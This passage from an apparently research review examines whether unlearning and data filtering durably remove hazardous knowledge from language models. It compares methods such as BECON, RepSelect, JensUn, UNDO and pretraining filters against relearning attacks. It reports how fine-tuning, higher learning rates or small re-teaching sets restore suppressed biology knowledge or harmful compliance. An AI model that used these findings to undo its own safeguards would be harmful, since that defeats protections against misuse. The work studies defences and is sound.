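The prediction that suppression lasts longer in a larger model assumes that models retain a short unlearning run as they retain other learning. The best support comes from Ramasesh and colleagues' work on image models, where larger pretrained models kept a briefly learned task better. But later training often gives an ordinary skill some incidental practice, since text on almost any subject exercises grammar and general vocabulary. Suppression gets little such practice, because hardly any ordinary text trains a model to fail at predicting facts about pathogens.

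The theory of Huang and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. In their simplified network, a feature's utility is proportional to its task's share of the training data. Once the data no longer includes unlearning examples, a feature that serves only the suppression has zero utility, however wide the network is. The suppression can then survive only if later training happens not to alter it.

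Later training on an unrelated subject is less likely to disturb the suppression. In the first-order formula, the effect of each step on K depends on g_K · g_B, the dot product of the gradients for K and for the new data. If different subjects interfere less in larger models, this product should be closer to zero, and harmless fine-tuning should disturb the suppression less. Deliberate re-teaching trains on K itself, so the product becomes g_K · g_K, which is positive at any model size unless the gradient vanishes. A larger model may therefore be less likely to regain the knowledge when a company fine-tunes it on internal documents, but its size may not prevent somebody from deliberately restoring that knowledge.

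During continued pretraining, most of the new text could disturb the suppression less in a larger model, but the larger model might also learn more from any stray documents about K. This is an inference from Huang and colleagues' results on rare tasks. The available studies of relearning at several model sizes don't test it because they cover only deliberate re-teaching.

### Relearning measured at several sizes

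Two recent studies come closest to a proper comparison of how well unlearning persists in models of different sizes, though neither matched the degree of unlearning across sizes. Both used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights after removing the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. These filtered models approximate models never exposed to medical knowledge, although some medical material remained in the text. They then applied RMU, which pushes activations in a random direction, to the filtered models. They also trained other models on the filtered text and suppressed medical knowledge throughout pretraining by taking one step of gradient ascent on medical documents after every 50 ordinary steps.

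To measure relearning, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed. They counted the fine-tuning tokens each model needed to predict other PubMed text as accurately as a model of the same size pretrained on unfiltered text. The table gives these counts in millions.

| Weights | Filtered only | Filtered, then RMU | Suppressed during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
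| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the filtered models, the estimated E fell slightly as model size increased, even though the larger models had a harder target. The target was harder because larger unfiltered models predict medical text better. This modestly supports the idea that larger models learn faster.

The difference between the RMU models and the filtered ones, which estimates S, was 0.04 to 0.05 million tokens at every size, so the suppression from RMU did not last longer in larger models. RMU had raised the loss on medical questions more in the two larger models than in the two smaller ones, so weaker unlearning in the larger models doesn't explain this.

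As the models grew, suppression during pretraining became more than five times as hard to undo. Glarou and Jaggi used the same number of medical tokens for RMU as for this method, so the amount of forget text can't account for the difference. Larger models seem to retain suppression better when it is part of pretraining than when it comes in a short run at the end. But the two methods also use different loss functions, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

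The models differed in training as well as size. Glarou and Jaggi trained each one on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest had a pretraining run about nine times as long as the smallest's, with about nine times as many suppression steps. They also made each step weaker in the largest model. They pretrained only one model of each kind at each size. Even the most resistant model reached the target after fine-tuning on 0.01% as many tokens as were used to pretrain it.

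The trend also depends on how the effort needed to undo the unlearning is measured. From the smallest RMU model to the largest, the number of tokens needed fell slightly, but the computing power rose roughly eightfold because each token takes more calculation in a larger model. The tokens needed as a share of the pretraining text fell to about a tenth of the smallest model's share. The number of tokens would matter most to somebody with little medical text, and the computing power to somebody with little hardware. A developer can use the share of pretraining to see how little training, relative to the original amount, can undo the unlearning.

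*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used this last kind of measure for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Larger models needed proportionally less fine-tuning to regain medical knowledge, whether the researchers had filtered the training text or applied RMU. This result alone is not very informative, since the proportion would fall even if the number of fine-tuning tokens stayed constant. But the proportion fell faster for RMU than for filtering, which is more informative because the choice of unit affects both methods in the same way.

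At 1.8 billion weights, the RMU model needed two thirds as many tokens to relearn medical text as a model trained without medical documents, even though RMU had given it a much higher initial loss on that text. These are savings in the sense used earlier, and the formula cost = S + (1 − r) × E gives a rough lower limit on r, the fraction of knowledge that survived. If E is the number of tokens the document-filtered model needed, then S + (1 − r) × E equals two thirds of E. Since S can't be negative, r must be at least one third.

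The estimate depends heavily on the reference model. Rathi and Radford also trained models on text in which a placeholder replaced each medical token. The RMU model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens as one of these models, which would put r at 92% or more. Document filtering leaves some medical passages in place, so it probably makes E too low. Replacing tokens removes more of this material, but it may also remove ordinary vocabulary that would help the model learn medicine later, which would make E too high.

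Compared with filtering alone, RMU made relearning harder in one study and easier in the other, most likely because the models differed in how much medical knowledge they had before RMU. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to filtered models, which had little medical knowledge to hide. Rathi and Radford treated RMU as an alternative to filtering, so their models had presumably learned medicine in full. If so, the two results together suggest that RMU hides more surviving knowledge as models grow, while the suppression stays about equally easy to undo. In the invented example, r would rise, E would fall a little and S would stay the same, so the unlearning of K would last less well in larger models.

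This reading is tentative. The two teams used different filters and mostly different optimisers, and Rathi and Radford don't appear to have adjusted RMU to produce the same degree of forgetting at each size. If RMU was less thorough in their larger models, that could also explain the faster recovery. Both studies also relied mainly on average loss on medical text, which can fall when a model adapts to the style of medical papers without recovering particular facts.

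### The gap to the largest models

Glarou and Jaggi's largest model had 1.03 billion weights, and Rathi and Radford's had 1.8 billion. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their best closed models, but DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. It has more than 370 times as many weights as the largest model in either study, or about 20 times as many counting only those used for each token.

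Unlearning methods in general have been tested on somewhat larger models. The survey *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) lists methods tested on models with 11 million to 30 billion weights, but only eight of the works used models with more than a billion. Ataee and Triantafillou later included a model with 32 billion. But testing a method on one large model doesn't show how results change with size, especially if nobody measures relearning.

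Training length adds to the uncertainty. Both relearning studies used models pretrained on about 20 tokens per weight. Many released models are trained for much longer, which leaves them with less spare capacity, so a trend found in lightly trained models might not hold for them.

### An experiment to separate the three effects

Separating the effects would require four versions of a model at each size. The first two are an ordinary model and its never-exposed reference. The other two are copies of these after unlearning. The unlearned reference isolates the suppression, because it has had the unlearning but has no earlier knowledge of K. Researchers would then teach K to three of the versions and record how much text each needed to reach a fixed score:

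- the reference, which gives E;
- the unlearned reference, which gives E + S;
- the unlearned ordinary model, which gives S + (1 − r)E.

Subtracting the first result from the second gives S. Subtracting the third from the second and dividing by E gives r. In the invented example, the large model with moderately lasting suppression would give results of 50, 90 and 55, so S is 90 − 50 = 40 and r is (90 − 55)/50 = 0.7. The untouched ordinary model provides the starting scores and a check that it knew K. Repeating this at several sizes would show which of the three quantities changes with size. The calculation assumes that S is the same in both unlearned models, which may be wrong if unlearning acts differently when there is knowledge to suppress.

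Matching the unlearning is the hardest part. The researchers would have to tune the method separately at each size until the ordinary model answered questions about K no better than the reference, with the same loss of other abilities. They would then apply the same settings to the reference. They would need several kinds of test question, because the larger models in Krishnan and colleagues' study failed one kind but passed another. The target score for relearning should also be the same at every size, because the larger models would face a harder task if each model had to match its own unfiltered counterpart.

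The later training should include unrelated text, related text without K, and part of K, with the remaining facts held out for testing. The unrelated text would test the most plausible benefit of size, which is that larger models have less interference, so harmless fine-tuning is less likely to undo the suppression. Each comparison would need several training runs to allow for chance differences. To separate the effect of size from that of spare capacity, one series of models should keep the number of pretraining tokens per weight constant as the models get larger, and another should increase it.

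Nobody has done this with very large models, probably because pretraining them takes so much computing power. At a constant number of tokens per weight, the computing power needed grows with the square of the model's size, so a model with 70 billion weights takes about 1,500 times as much as one with 1.8 billion. Existing models could supply part of the series. Rathi and Radford's models cover the smaller sizes, and O'Brien and colleagues have filtered and unfiltered versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, which they tested with up to 10,000 steps of re-teaching. But the two sets differ in subject and training data, so combining them would not isolate the effect of size.

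Invented facts would allow a version that needs only one pretraining run per model size. Researchers could write three similar groups of facts and put only the first into the pretraining text. They would then unlearn the first two groups and teach all three. The third group would give E, the second E + S, and the first S + (1 − r)E. However, unlearning might also suppress the third group, especially if it works through a shift shared by all the invented facts, and this would make E look too high and S too low. Teaching the third group to a copy of the model from before unlearning would avoid this problem without another pretraining run.

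## Ways to make removal last

The formula above, cost = S + (1 − r) × E, implies two ways to make removed knowledge harder to recover. A developer can make the suppression harder to undo, which raises S, or leave less of the knowledge in the weights, which lowers r. Methods that adjust a finished model mostly seem to do the first, even when their names suggest the second. To do the second, a developer can start again with new weights, either by filtering the pretraining text or by training a fresh model to copy the outputs of an unlearned one.

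### Flat regions around the unlearned weights

Ordinary unlearning takes account of a model's behaviour only at its current weights. Later training moves the weights, so a model can give no dangerous answers and still be one small step away from giving them. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Fan and colleagues applied to unlearning in 2025, looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood is safe. It minimises

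max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + ε),

where L_forget is an unlearning loss that is high when the model still gives the removed answers, ε is a change to the weights θ, and ρ is the size of the largest change considered. In practice, SAM estimates the worst change with a single step of length ρ along the gradient, computes the gradient again at that point, and uses it to update θ. An unlearning step therefore needs about twice as much computing.

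Suppose unlearning could end at either of two points. At the first, the model gives a dangerous answer with a probability of 1%, but a small change to the weights could raise this to 60%. At the second, the probability is 3%, and no change of that size raises it above 5%. Ordinary unlearning would tend towards the first point and SAM towards the second.

The protection may not extend beyond the flat region. Lee and colleagues included SAM in tests on small models that had unlearned either Korean or multiplication and division. SAM's results got much worse as they lengthened the re-teaching from 40 steps to 500.

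*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) flattens the loss on dangerous text more directly. Its method, BECON, simulates one re-teaching step of fixed length ρ and penalises the model for any resulting drop in that loss. The drop is approximately ρ‖g_K‖, where g_K is the gradient of the loss on the dangerous knowledge K, so the penalty creates a plateau where this gradient is small. To first order, a re-teaching step with learning rate η lowers the loss on K by η‖g_K‖², so shrinking the gradient to a tenth of its size reduces the effect of each step to a hundredth.

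An attacker could respond by raising the learning rate a hundredfold. BECON is therefore also designed to increase the condition number, which is the ratio between the steepest and the gentlest curvature of the loss. If the steepest curvature is 100, plain gradient descent overshoots at any learning rate above 2/100, or 0.02. If the gentlest curvature is 0.1, each step at a learning rate of 0.01 closes only 0.1% of the remaining distance in that direction, so it takes about 700 steps to cover half of it. The protection should be weaker against the Adam optimiser, which rescales small gradients. With Adam, a gradient a tenth as large makes each step about a tenth as effective, rather than a hundredth.

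Nguyen and colleagues added these penalties to NPO and unlearned the WMDP biology material from Zephyr-7B. They then retrained the model on samples from the forget set. After three passes, its accuracy on the biology questions had risen from 26% to 51% with NPO alone but was still about 26% with BECON. When they increased the number of samples to 60, accuracy reached 63% with NPO and 36% with BECON.

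Sixty samples is very little re-teaching. Nguyen and colleagues used more in a separate experiment, on harmful behaviour rather than knowledge. They applied BECON to Llama 2 7B and then trained the model to follow harmful instructions. It gave harmful responses to 1% of test prompts after five passes through the data, 27% after twenty and 50% after fifty. With five passes, raising the learning rate fivefold increased the figure from 1% to 34%. Nguyen and colleagues accept that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. BECON also lowered the model's score from 76.3% to 71.7% on a test of school science and from 59.0% to 55.3% on one of common sense, although its MMLU score hardly changed.

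The same experiment included an older defence, Tamper-Resistant Safeguards (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training to teach the model to withstand them. Its protection was much weaker than hoped, and the model gave harmful responses to 43% of prompts after only five passes and 51% after ten. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it is resource-intensive and delicate. They cite two groups, led by Che and Qi, who found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made models write less fluently and damaged unrelated abilities.

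### Several suppressions in place of one

Retraining on a few unlearned facts often restores the others because one shared mechanism blocks them all. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, try to create several mechanisms. They divide the forget set into parts, say A, B and C, and unlearn in stages:

1. unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C;
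2. unlearn A and B while training it to keep C;
3. unlearn A, B and C.

The first stage forces the model to block A without blocking B or C. The second may add a block on A and B together, and the third a block on all three. Retraining the model on B then removes the second and third blocks, which brings back C, but the first block, which covers only A, stays in place. Retraining on A removes all three blocks.

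In a simple classifier, retraining on B restored accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning but only to 30% after layered unlearning. Retraining on A restored B almost completely in both cases. Qian and colleagues then tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP and two other sets of questions. They retrained it on every possible combination of parts and recorded the best accuracy it reached on the rest. Layering made RMU more resistant to retraining, again mostly in one direction. Layering helped SimNPO less, but more evenly.

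Retraining on plain text about the removed subject recovered more than retraining on multiple-choice questions, by an average of 5% for ordinary RMU. For layered RMU, the difference was 10% when the model retrained on later parts and answered questions about earlier ones, so some of the apparent protection depended on the question format. Qian and colleagues considered only models whose accuracy on the retain set had fallen by at most 10%, a generous allowance.

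Layering may be useful if a developer can guess what an attacker lacks. The most dangerous facts could go into the first part, where retraining on more widely available facts would be least likely to restore them. But every layer is a form of suppression, and the method gives little protection against someone who has text on the whole subject.

### A gentler loss and longer unlearning

Unlearning for longer can make removal more durable, but with most losses it also ruins the model. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, address this with JensUn, which trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions from the forget set and to keep its original output probabilities on the retain set. Both parts of the loss use the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

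JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M),

where P and Q are two sets of output probabilities, M is their average, and KL is the divergence introduced earlier.

JensUn's advantage comes at the start of unlearning. Let q be the probability the model assigns to the next word of "No idea". The total size of the gradient with respect to the model's output scores is 2(1 − q) for ordinary training on that phrase and q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) for JensUn. When q is 0.001, these are 2.0 and 0.007. Ordinary training therefore starts with large changes, when the retain loss has a gradient of zero and cannot counteract them. JensUn starts with small changes, and the two parts of its loss stay roughly in balance.

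Singh and colleagues tested this with 100 questions on five little-known historical subjects, such as the Cod Wars, which Llama 3.2 3B had learned in pretraining. They asked each question in fifteen different wordings, with and without other examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. The original model got 76% of the facts right at least once, and the unlearned model got none right. Unlearning lowered the MMLU score from 59.6% to 57.7% and accuracy on related questions from 60.1% to 56.0%. A language model rated the unlearned model's general answers about equal to the original's.

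JensUn's removal held up well under further training. After 400 steps of unlearning, the model got 1% of the facts right, and training on either unrelated data or the retain set raised this only to 3%. With gradient difference, the same training brought back around half of the facts. RMU was fairly stable too, rising from 11% to 14% on unrelated data and to 23% on the retain set. JensUn was less stable with only 200 steps of unlearning, when training on the retain set restored 23%. In a harder test, Singh and colleagues retrained the model on two of the five subjects and asked about the other three. The model got 5% of those facts right after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000.

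These facts came from pretraining, so the result is more relevant to dangerous knowledge than most tests on TOFU. But a field like virology contains far more than a hundred facts. When Singh and colleagues used JensUn to remove knowledge about famous people from another model, doubling the number of people from 10 to 20 raised the share of questions about them that it could still answer from 6% to 17%. With ten people, accuracy on questions the model was meant to keep answering had already fallen from 61% to 42%, although MMLU was almost unchanged. The loss also rewards a refusal, and nothing in it removes the underlying fact. The account of its gradients explains why the model still works after long unlearning, but not why the facts don't return afterwards.

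### Avoiding the directions that retraining restores

Xiao and colleagues found that retraining mainly reverses changes along the directions that many texts share. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) measured how much unlearning and retraining overlap in such directions, using the 50 along which a model's activations varied most on dangerous biology text. Of the weight change within all the directions they analysed in Llama 3.1 8B, these 50 contained 34% for retraining, 33% to 41% for four common unlearning methods, and about 6% for RepSelect.

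RepSelect first trains a small set of added weights on the forget set, to bring out knowledge or behaviour that the model would not normally show. It then goes through the forget set once and adds up the gradients of an unlearning loss without yet changing the model. Before applying the total, it weakens the strongest directions in it. If λᵢ is the strength of direction i and λ_min is the smallest strength among the 512 strongest directions, RepSelect keeps only the fraction

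λ_min / λᵢ

of the change along direction i. With strengths of 10, 5 and 1, it keeps 10%, 20% and 100%. The remaining change falls mostly on directions specific to the dangerous text. RepSelect applies it in one update and discards the added weights, and the whole procedure takes 5 to 20 minutes.

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three models, the largest with 15.7 billion weights, and five kinds of material. After unlearning, they retrained each model for ten passes on examples that were separate from the test questions. The biology examples were 282 texts, three for each of about 94 facts. After retraining, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times that of the best of five other methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the biology answers was 1.7% before retraining and at most 3.3% during it. An attacker who knew how RepSelect worked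 and concentrated on the directions it had changed raised the probability to only 2.3%. MMLU scores stayed within 1% to 2% of the original.

The factor of 4 to 40 overstates RepSelect's advantage in durability. Unlearning with each method stopped once the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text had changed by a small fixed amount. By then, NPO and RMU had hardly reduced the biology answers in Llama, so there was little removal for retraining to undo. The comparison shows that RepSelect removes more with the same side effects. The absolute figures are better evidence that its removal lasts, at least against retraining on a few hundred texts.

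### Training a fresh model on the unlearned one's outputs

All of these methods keep the weights that stored the knowledge. In the Korean experiment described earlier, Lee and colleagues used a perfect teacher, one that had never seen Korean. A model trained from its original weights to match the teacher's outputs could still relearn Korean quickly, while a student that started from random weights could not. The practical question is whether an ordinary unlearned model can serve as the teacher.

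Lee and colleagues tested whether distillation makes removal last, using 100-million-parameter models. They suppressed Korean in one set of models, and multiplication and division in another, using gradient difference, RMU or a method that pushes the output probabilities towards uniformity. They then trained a randomly initialised student of the same size to match each suppressed model's probabilities. During 500 steps of retraining on the suppressed material, the students relearned it much more slowly than their teachers. In some cases they relearned almost as slowly as a model trained from scratch on data with that material filtered out.

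The training text can still include dangerous material, but the student learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions for that text, and the teacher no longer predicts the dangerous continuation. A fact that remains in the teacher's weights without affecting its outputs can therefore hardly reach the student. Knowledge that still affects the outputs, even through small differences in probability, can be passed on, so the result depends on how well the teacher was unlearned. In arithmetic, the teacher unlearned with RMU had only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the forgotten operations, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the uniformity method. The student trained from the RMU teacher was also less resistant to re-teaching.

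Training a student from scratch costs far more than ordinary unlearning. Lee and colleagues reduce the cost with a variant called UNDO, which starts the student from damaged weights:

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN.

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. The student is identical to the unlearned model at α = 0 and retains nothing of it at α = 1. A larger α made relearning slower, but repair took more computing power. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computing power. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires labels for all of it. The noise that Siddiqui and colleagues added to image classifiers probably worked for a similar reason.

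The results were less impressive on dangerous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with α = 0.25 to Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary pretrained model, and tested it on WMDP biology and cybersecurity. Relearning became slower in every case, but the model lost 4.9 points on MMLU on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers repaired the model with text equal to only 0.015% of its pretraining data, which probably explains much of the loss. A large developer could afford to use more text. Many developers already train small models to copy larger ones because the small ones are cheaper to run, and applying unlearning to the larger model first would add little to their costs.

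### Filtering the pretraining text

A model can't reveal a fact that was missing from its training text and that it couldn't infer from that text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested how far this protects a model of realistic design, with 6.9 billion weights. They trained it on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more instructions and specialised material.

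The pipeline used two filters. The first flagged any document that contained at least two keywords from a list, which a language model had extracted from the 24,453 documents of the WMDP biology forget set. The second, a classifier trained on about 198,000 documents, checked the flagged documents and restored those that seemed harmless. The strict version used only the keyword filter and discarded 8.4% of documents in the first training stage and 9.4% in the second. The milder version differed only in the second stage, where it added the classifier and discarded 5.0%. Running the full pipeline took a day and a half on 80 processors and less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

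The filtered models scored at chance when they rated each biology answer without seeing the alternatives, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining and pushes the activations for dangerous text away from their original directions. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on the separately rated answers.

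O'Brien and colleagues tried to re-teach the models the dangerous knowledge by training them on the WMDP forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Two runs changed all the weights, and two trained only a small set of added weights. The filtered models resisted relearning for more than ten times as long as the protected ones. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology unchanged, as one would expect if the knowledge is missing from those models rather than hidden.

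O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms. Anyone who can run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They think good data would be harder to get, because the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce and cover only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Their models were also modest. They stopped improving the unfiltered model when it reached about 50% on the biology questions, so a stronger model might piece together more from what the filter leaves.

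Filtering training data does not stop a model from using dangerous text that somebody supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by the same test. The weakness could be useful for a hosted model, because the provider could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology only for vetted researchers.

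Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than for removing tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any text. They also tried teaching models false biology in place of the removed facts, but this had no convincing benefit and often raised the models' scores.

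### Conflicting measures of resistance

Filtering looks far weaker in the experiments of Glarou and Jaggi, whose filtered models needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3,000 times as many tokens. The results probably differ mainly because the teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped training when the average loss on medical papers reached the unfiltered model's level. A hundred thousand tokens is a few dozen papers at most, which can contain only a small fraction of what the unfiltered model had read about medicine, so the filtered models must have caught up largely by learning how such papers are written. Questions about specific facts are a better test of whether dangerous knowledge has returned.

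Measured by average loss, Glarou and Jaggi's largest model relearned medicine 20 times as slowly after suppression throughout pretraining as after filtering alone. Their method looked less effective when they tested it with medical questions. After about 16 million tokens of re-teaching, the suppressed model still did worse on these questions than the filtered one, but no worse than a model trained without suppression on more finely filtered text.

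Rathi and Radford developed this finer filter, which removes individual tokens and leaves the rest of the document. If a biography contains one sentence about a drug, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole biography. The token filter replaces medical words with placeholders, which don't count towards the loss. They measured the effect by estimating how much computing power it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally badly. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, it would take less than 1/7,000 of the computing power used to train the filtered model, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. By this measure, both filters had more effect on larger models.

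Token filtering did no noticeable harm to the model's scores on biology or other subjects. It also made the model easier to train to refuse medical questions, which removes the common worry that a model must know a subject to recognise what it should refuse. In Glarou and Jaggi's version, however, token filtering raised the largest model's loss on biology questions by 1.01, compared with 0.44 for document filtering and 0.59 for filtering with suppression. How much token filtering damages neighbouring subjects therefore depends on how the filter is set.

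### Whether large models make filters obsolete

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, conclude that with enough computing power, models do best when trained on unfiltered data. They studied a different kind of filter from the one in *Deep Ignorance*, so their result is not a direct objection to that paper. Their filters select for quality, discarding repetitive, badly written or non-English web pages. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion weights on samples of the web and on filtered versions of the same samples. Small models did better with filtering, but models with 330 million weights or more did better without it once they had gone through the data enough times.

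Mohri and colleagues measured success by how well a model predicted general text. Someone who filters out pathogen research wants the model to predict certain text badly, so a result about average prediction can't show that such a filter fails. The five filters that Mohri and colleagues tested also kept only 2% to 50% of the web text, while O'Brien and colleagues kept more than 90% of their documents. For a collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that raw web text would outperform filtered text only after about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far.

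Another of their findings does matter for safety. Large models learned something useful even from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, presumably because related words still appeared together. A large model might likewise learn from scraps of dangerous material that a filter misses. If developers also stop discarding low-quality pages, a safety filter will have much more text to check. However, Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, even though their classifiers made mistakes. Their largest model was still small, so this result may not hold for the models that matter most.

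Commercial practice is hard to judge. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content but did not say precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is somewhat more specific. It describes removing pornography and personal information from the pretraining text, and leaves filters for individual harms to future models.

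### Knowledge confined to removable weights

Filtering requires a developer to find nearly all the dangerous text before training starts. Gradient routing, which Rathi and Radford attribute to Cloud and colleagues (2024) and Shilov and colleagues (2025), is meant to relax this requirement. The developer sets aside some of the model's weights for the dangerous subject. When a batch contains text labelled as dangerous, training masks the gradient so that only those weights change. After pretraining, the developer deletes those weights.

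The hope is that the reserved weights will also store what the model learns from unlabelled dangerous text. Once those weights predict such text well, an unlabelled document produces little error for the other weights to correct. Rough labels might then be enough, because the model would do part of the sorting itself. A developer could also keep the complete model for vetted users and release only the reduced one.

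Deletion removes only the knowledge stored in the reserved weights. If the general weights learn some of it early in training, before the reserved ones have learned the subject, that part will remain. The general weights may also come to depend on the reserved ones for ordinary biology, so that deleting the reserved weights would make the model worse at it.

Glarou and Jaggi found that starting suppression later in pretraining made the medical knowledge harder to re-teach. In their model with 521 million weights, though, starting at the beginning made re-teaching about 85% as hard as starting 60% of the way through, and did less harm to general knowledge and biology. They suggest that larger models separate medicine from other subjects earlier in training, so suppression can target it sooner.

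### The options compared

The table covers the methods for which the experiments above give results on later training.

| Method | Persistence in tests | Cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | Much weaker after 500 steps than after 40 | About twice the computing per unlearning step | Depend on the unlearning loss it modifies |
| BECON | 36% on biology after re-teaching with 60 samples, against 63% without it | Several extra gradient calculations per step | Up to 4.6 points on general tests in a related experiment |
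| Layered Unlearning | Earlier parts resist retraining on later parts | One round of unlearning per part | Up to 10% on the retain set |
| JensUn | 3% of facts known after harmless training, 15% after 1,000 steps on related subjects | A few hundred steps | 2 points on MMLU, 4 on related questions |
| RepSelect | Biology answers at 3.3% probability after ten passes over 282 texts | 5 to 20 minutes | 1% to 2% on MMLU |
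| Fresh or partly fresh student | Close to a never-exposed model after 500 steps in the best cases | A new training run, or 60% to 80% of one | 4.9 points on MMLU in the WMDP test |
| Document filtering | Resisted 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | Under 1% of training, but only before pretraining | None found on general tests |
| Token filtering | About twice as many tokens to re-teach as document filtering, at 1 billion weights | A classifier run over every token before pretraining | None to moderate on biology |
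| Filtering with suppression | 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone, by average loss | About 2% more training steps | Slight on biology |

Readers can't use the persistence column to rank the methods, because the tests differed so much in strength. RepSelect was tested with 282 texts and document filtering with 24,453 documents. A developer with a finished model can use only the first six methods. Among those, JensUn and RepSelect have the most encouraging results relative to their drawbacks. Testing both with the re-teaching that O'Brien and colleagues used would be fairer, and the models needed are already public.

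## Models that are updated again and again

Most tests so far apply one round of training after one round of unlearning. A model in use may go through many more rounds of both, as its developer teaches it new subjects, changes how it answers and removes further knowledge. Two models trained on the same data can then forget different things because the data came in a different order.

### The same data in a different order

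The usual ideal for unlearning is retrain equivalence, in which the unlearned model behaves just like one trained from scratch without the forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that local unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set, cannot reach this ideal for every training history. Gradient ascent is local, and so is NPO without a retain term.

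Their proof concerns a linear model with more weights than it needs to fit its data. One copy trains on data set A and then B, the other on B and then A, and a penalty keeps each stage close to the weights it started from. Many settings of the weights fit the data, so the two copies end up at slightly different ones. Both then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent on the squared error. For a single forgotten example with input x, each step multiplies the gap between the two copies' predictions by 1 + ρ, where ρ is 2η|x|² and η is the learning rate. After t steps,

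gap = (1 + ρ)ᵗ × initial gap.

If ρ is 0.1 and the copies start 0.01 apart, they are about 1.2 apart after 50 steps. Yu and colleagues prove that the gap also grows exponentially on general test data. Once the gap is large enough, at most one of the copies can be close to the retrained model.

The experiments with language models largely avoid the objection that retraining also depends on order, so each copy should have its own target. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five models with roughly 1 to 14 billion weights in four stages: following instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They kept the first three stages in the same order but put the refusals first, second, third or last, then made each model unlearn the refusals. Without the refusal stage, all four histories are the same, so all four versions of a model share one retrained counterpart.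 The versions still diverged within a few steps of unlearning. In the two largest models, the effect on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points between histories.

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when it came directly after the refusal stage. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect.

The training order also affected whether unlearning one answer suppressed a reworded version of it. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on three responses to each of 40 unsafe prompts: a refusal and two differently worded answers that complied. They taught the responses in six different orders, then used gradient ascent on one of the two compliant answers. In four of the orders, only that answer became less likely. In the other two, the second compliant answer also became less likely, and both ended up less likely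 than the refusal. A developer who had tested the method only on one of the last two models would have been wrong to expect it to suppress both answers in the other four.

The theorem doesn't cover methods that use a retain set, such as gradient difference and RMU, or methods that prepare for unlearning during the original training. The experiments also removed responses learned in fine-tuning, and nobody retrained the models afterwards to see what would return. The experiments are good evidence that a test result applies only to the model tested, with its particular training history, but they don't show which order of training makes the removal of dangerous knowledge last.

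### What is forgotten first

Safety training seems to be unusually easy to lose. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on pairs of tasks in both orders, with the same number of examples for each task. Each pair combined an ability task, such as answering school science questions, with a safety task, such as recognising toxic statements or avoiding stereotypes. In all nine pairs, the model lost more performance on the first task when that was the safety task. The average loss was 17.9 percentage points for safety tasks and 3.8 for ability tasks. In the worst case, accuracy on a test of social stereotypes fell from 98% to 51% after training on common-sense questions.

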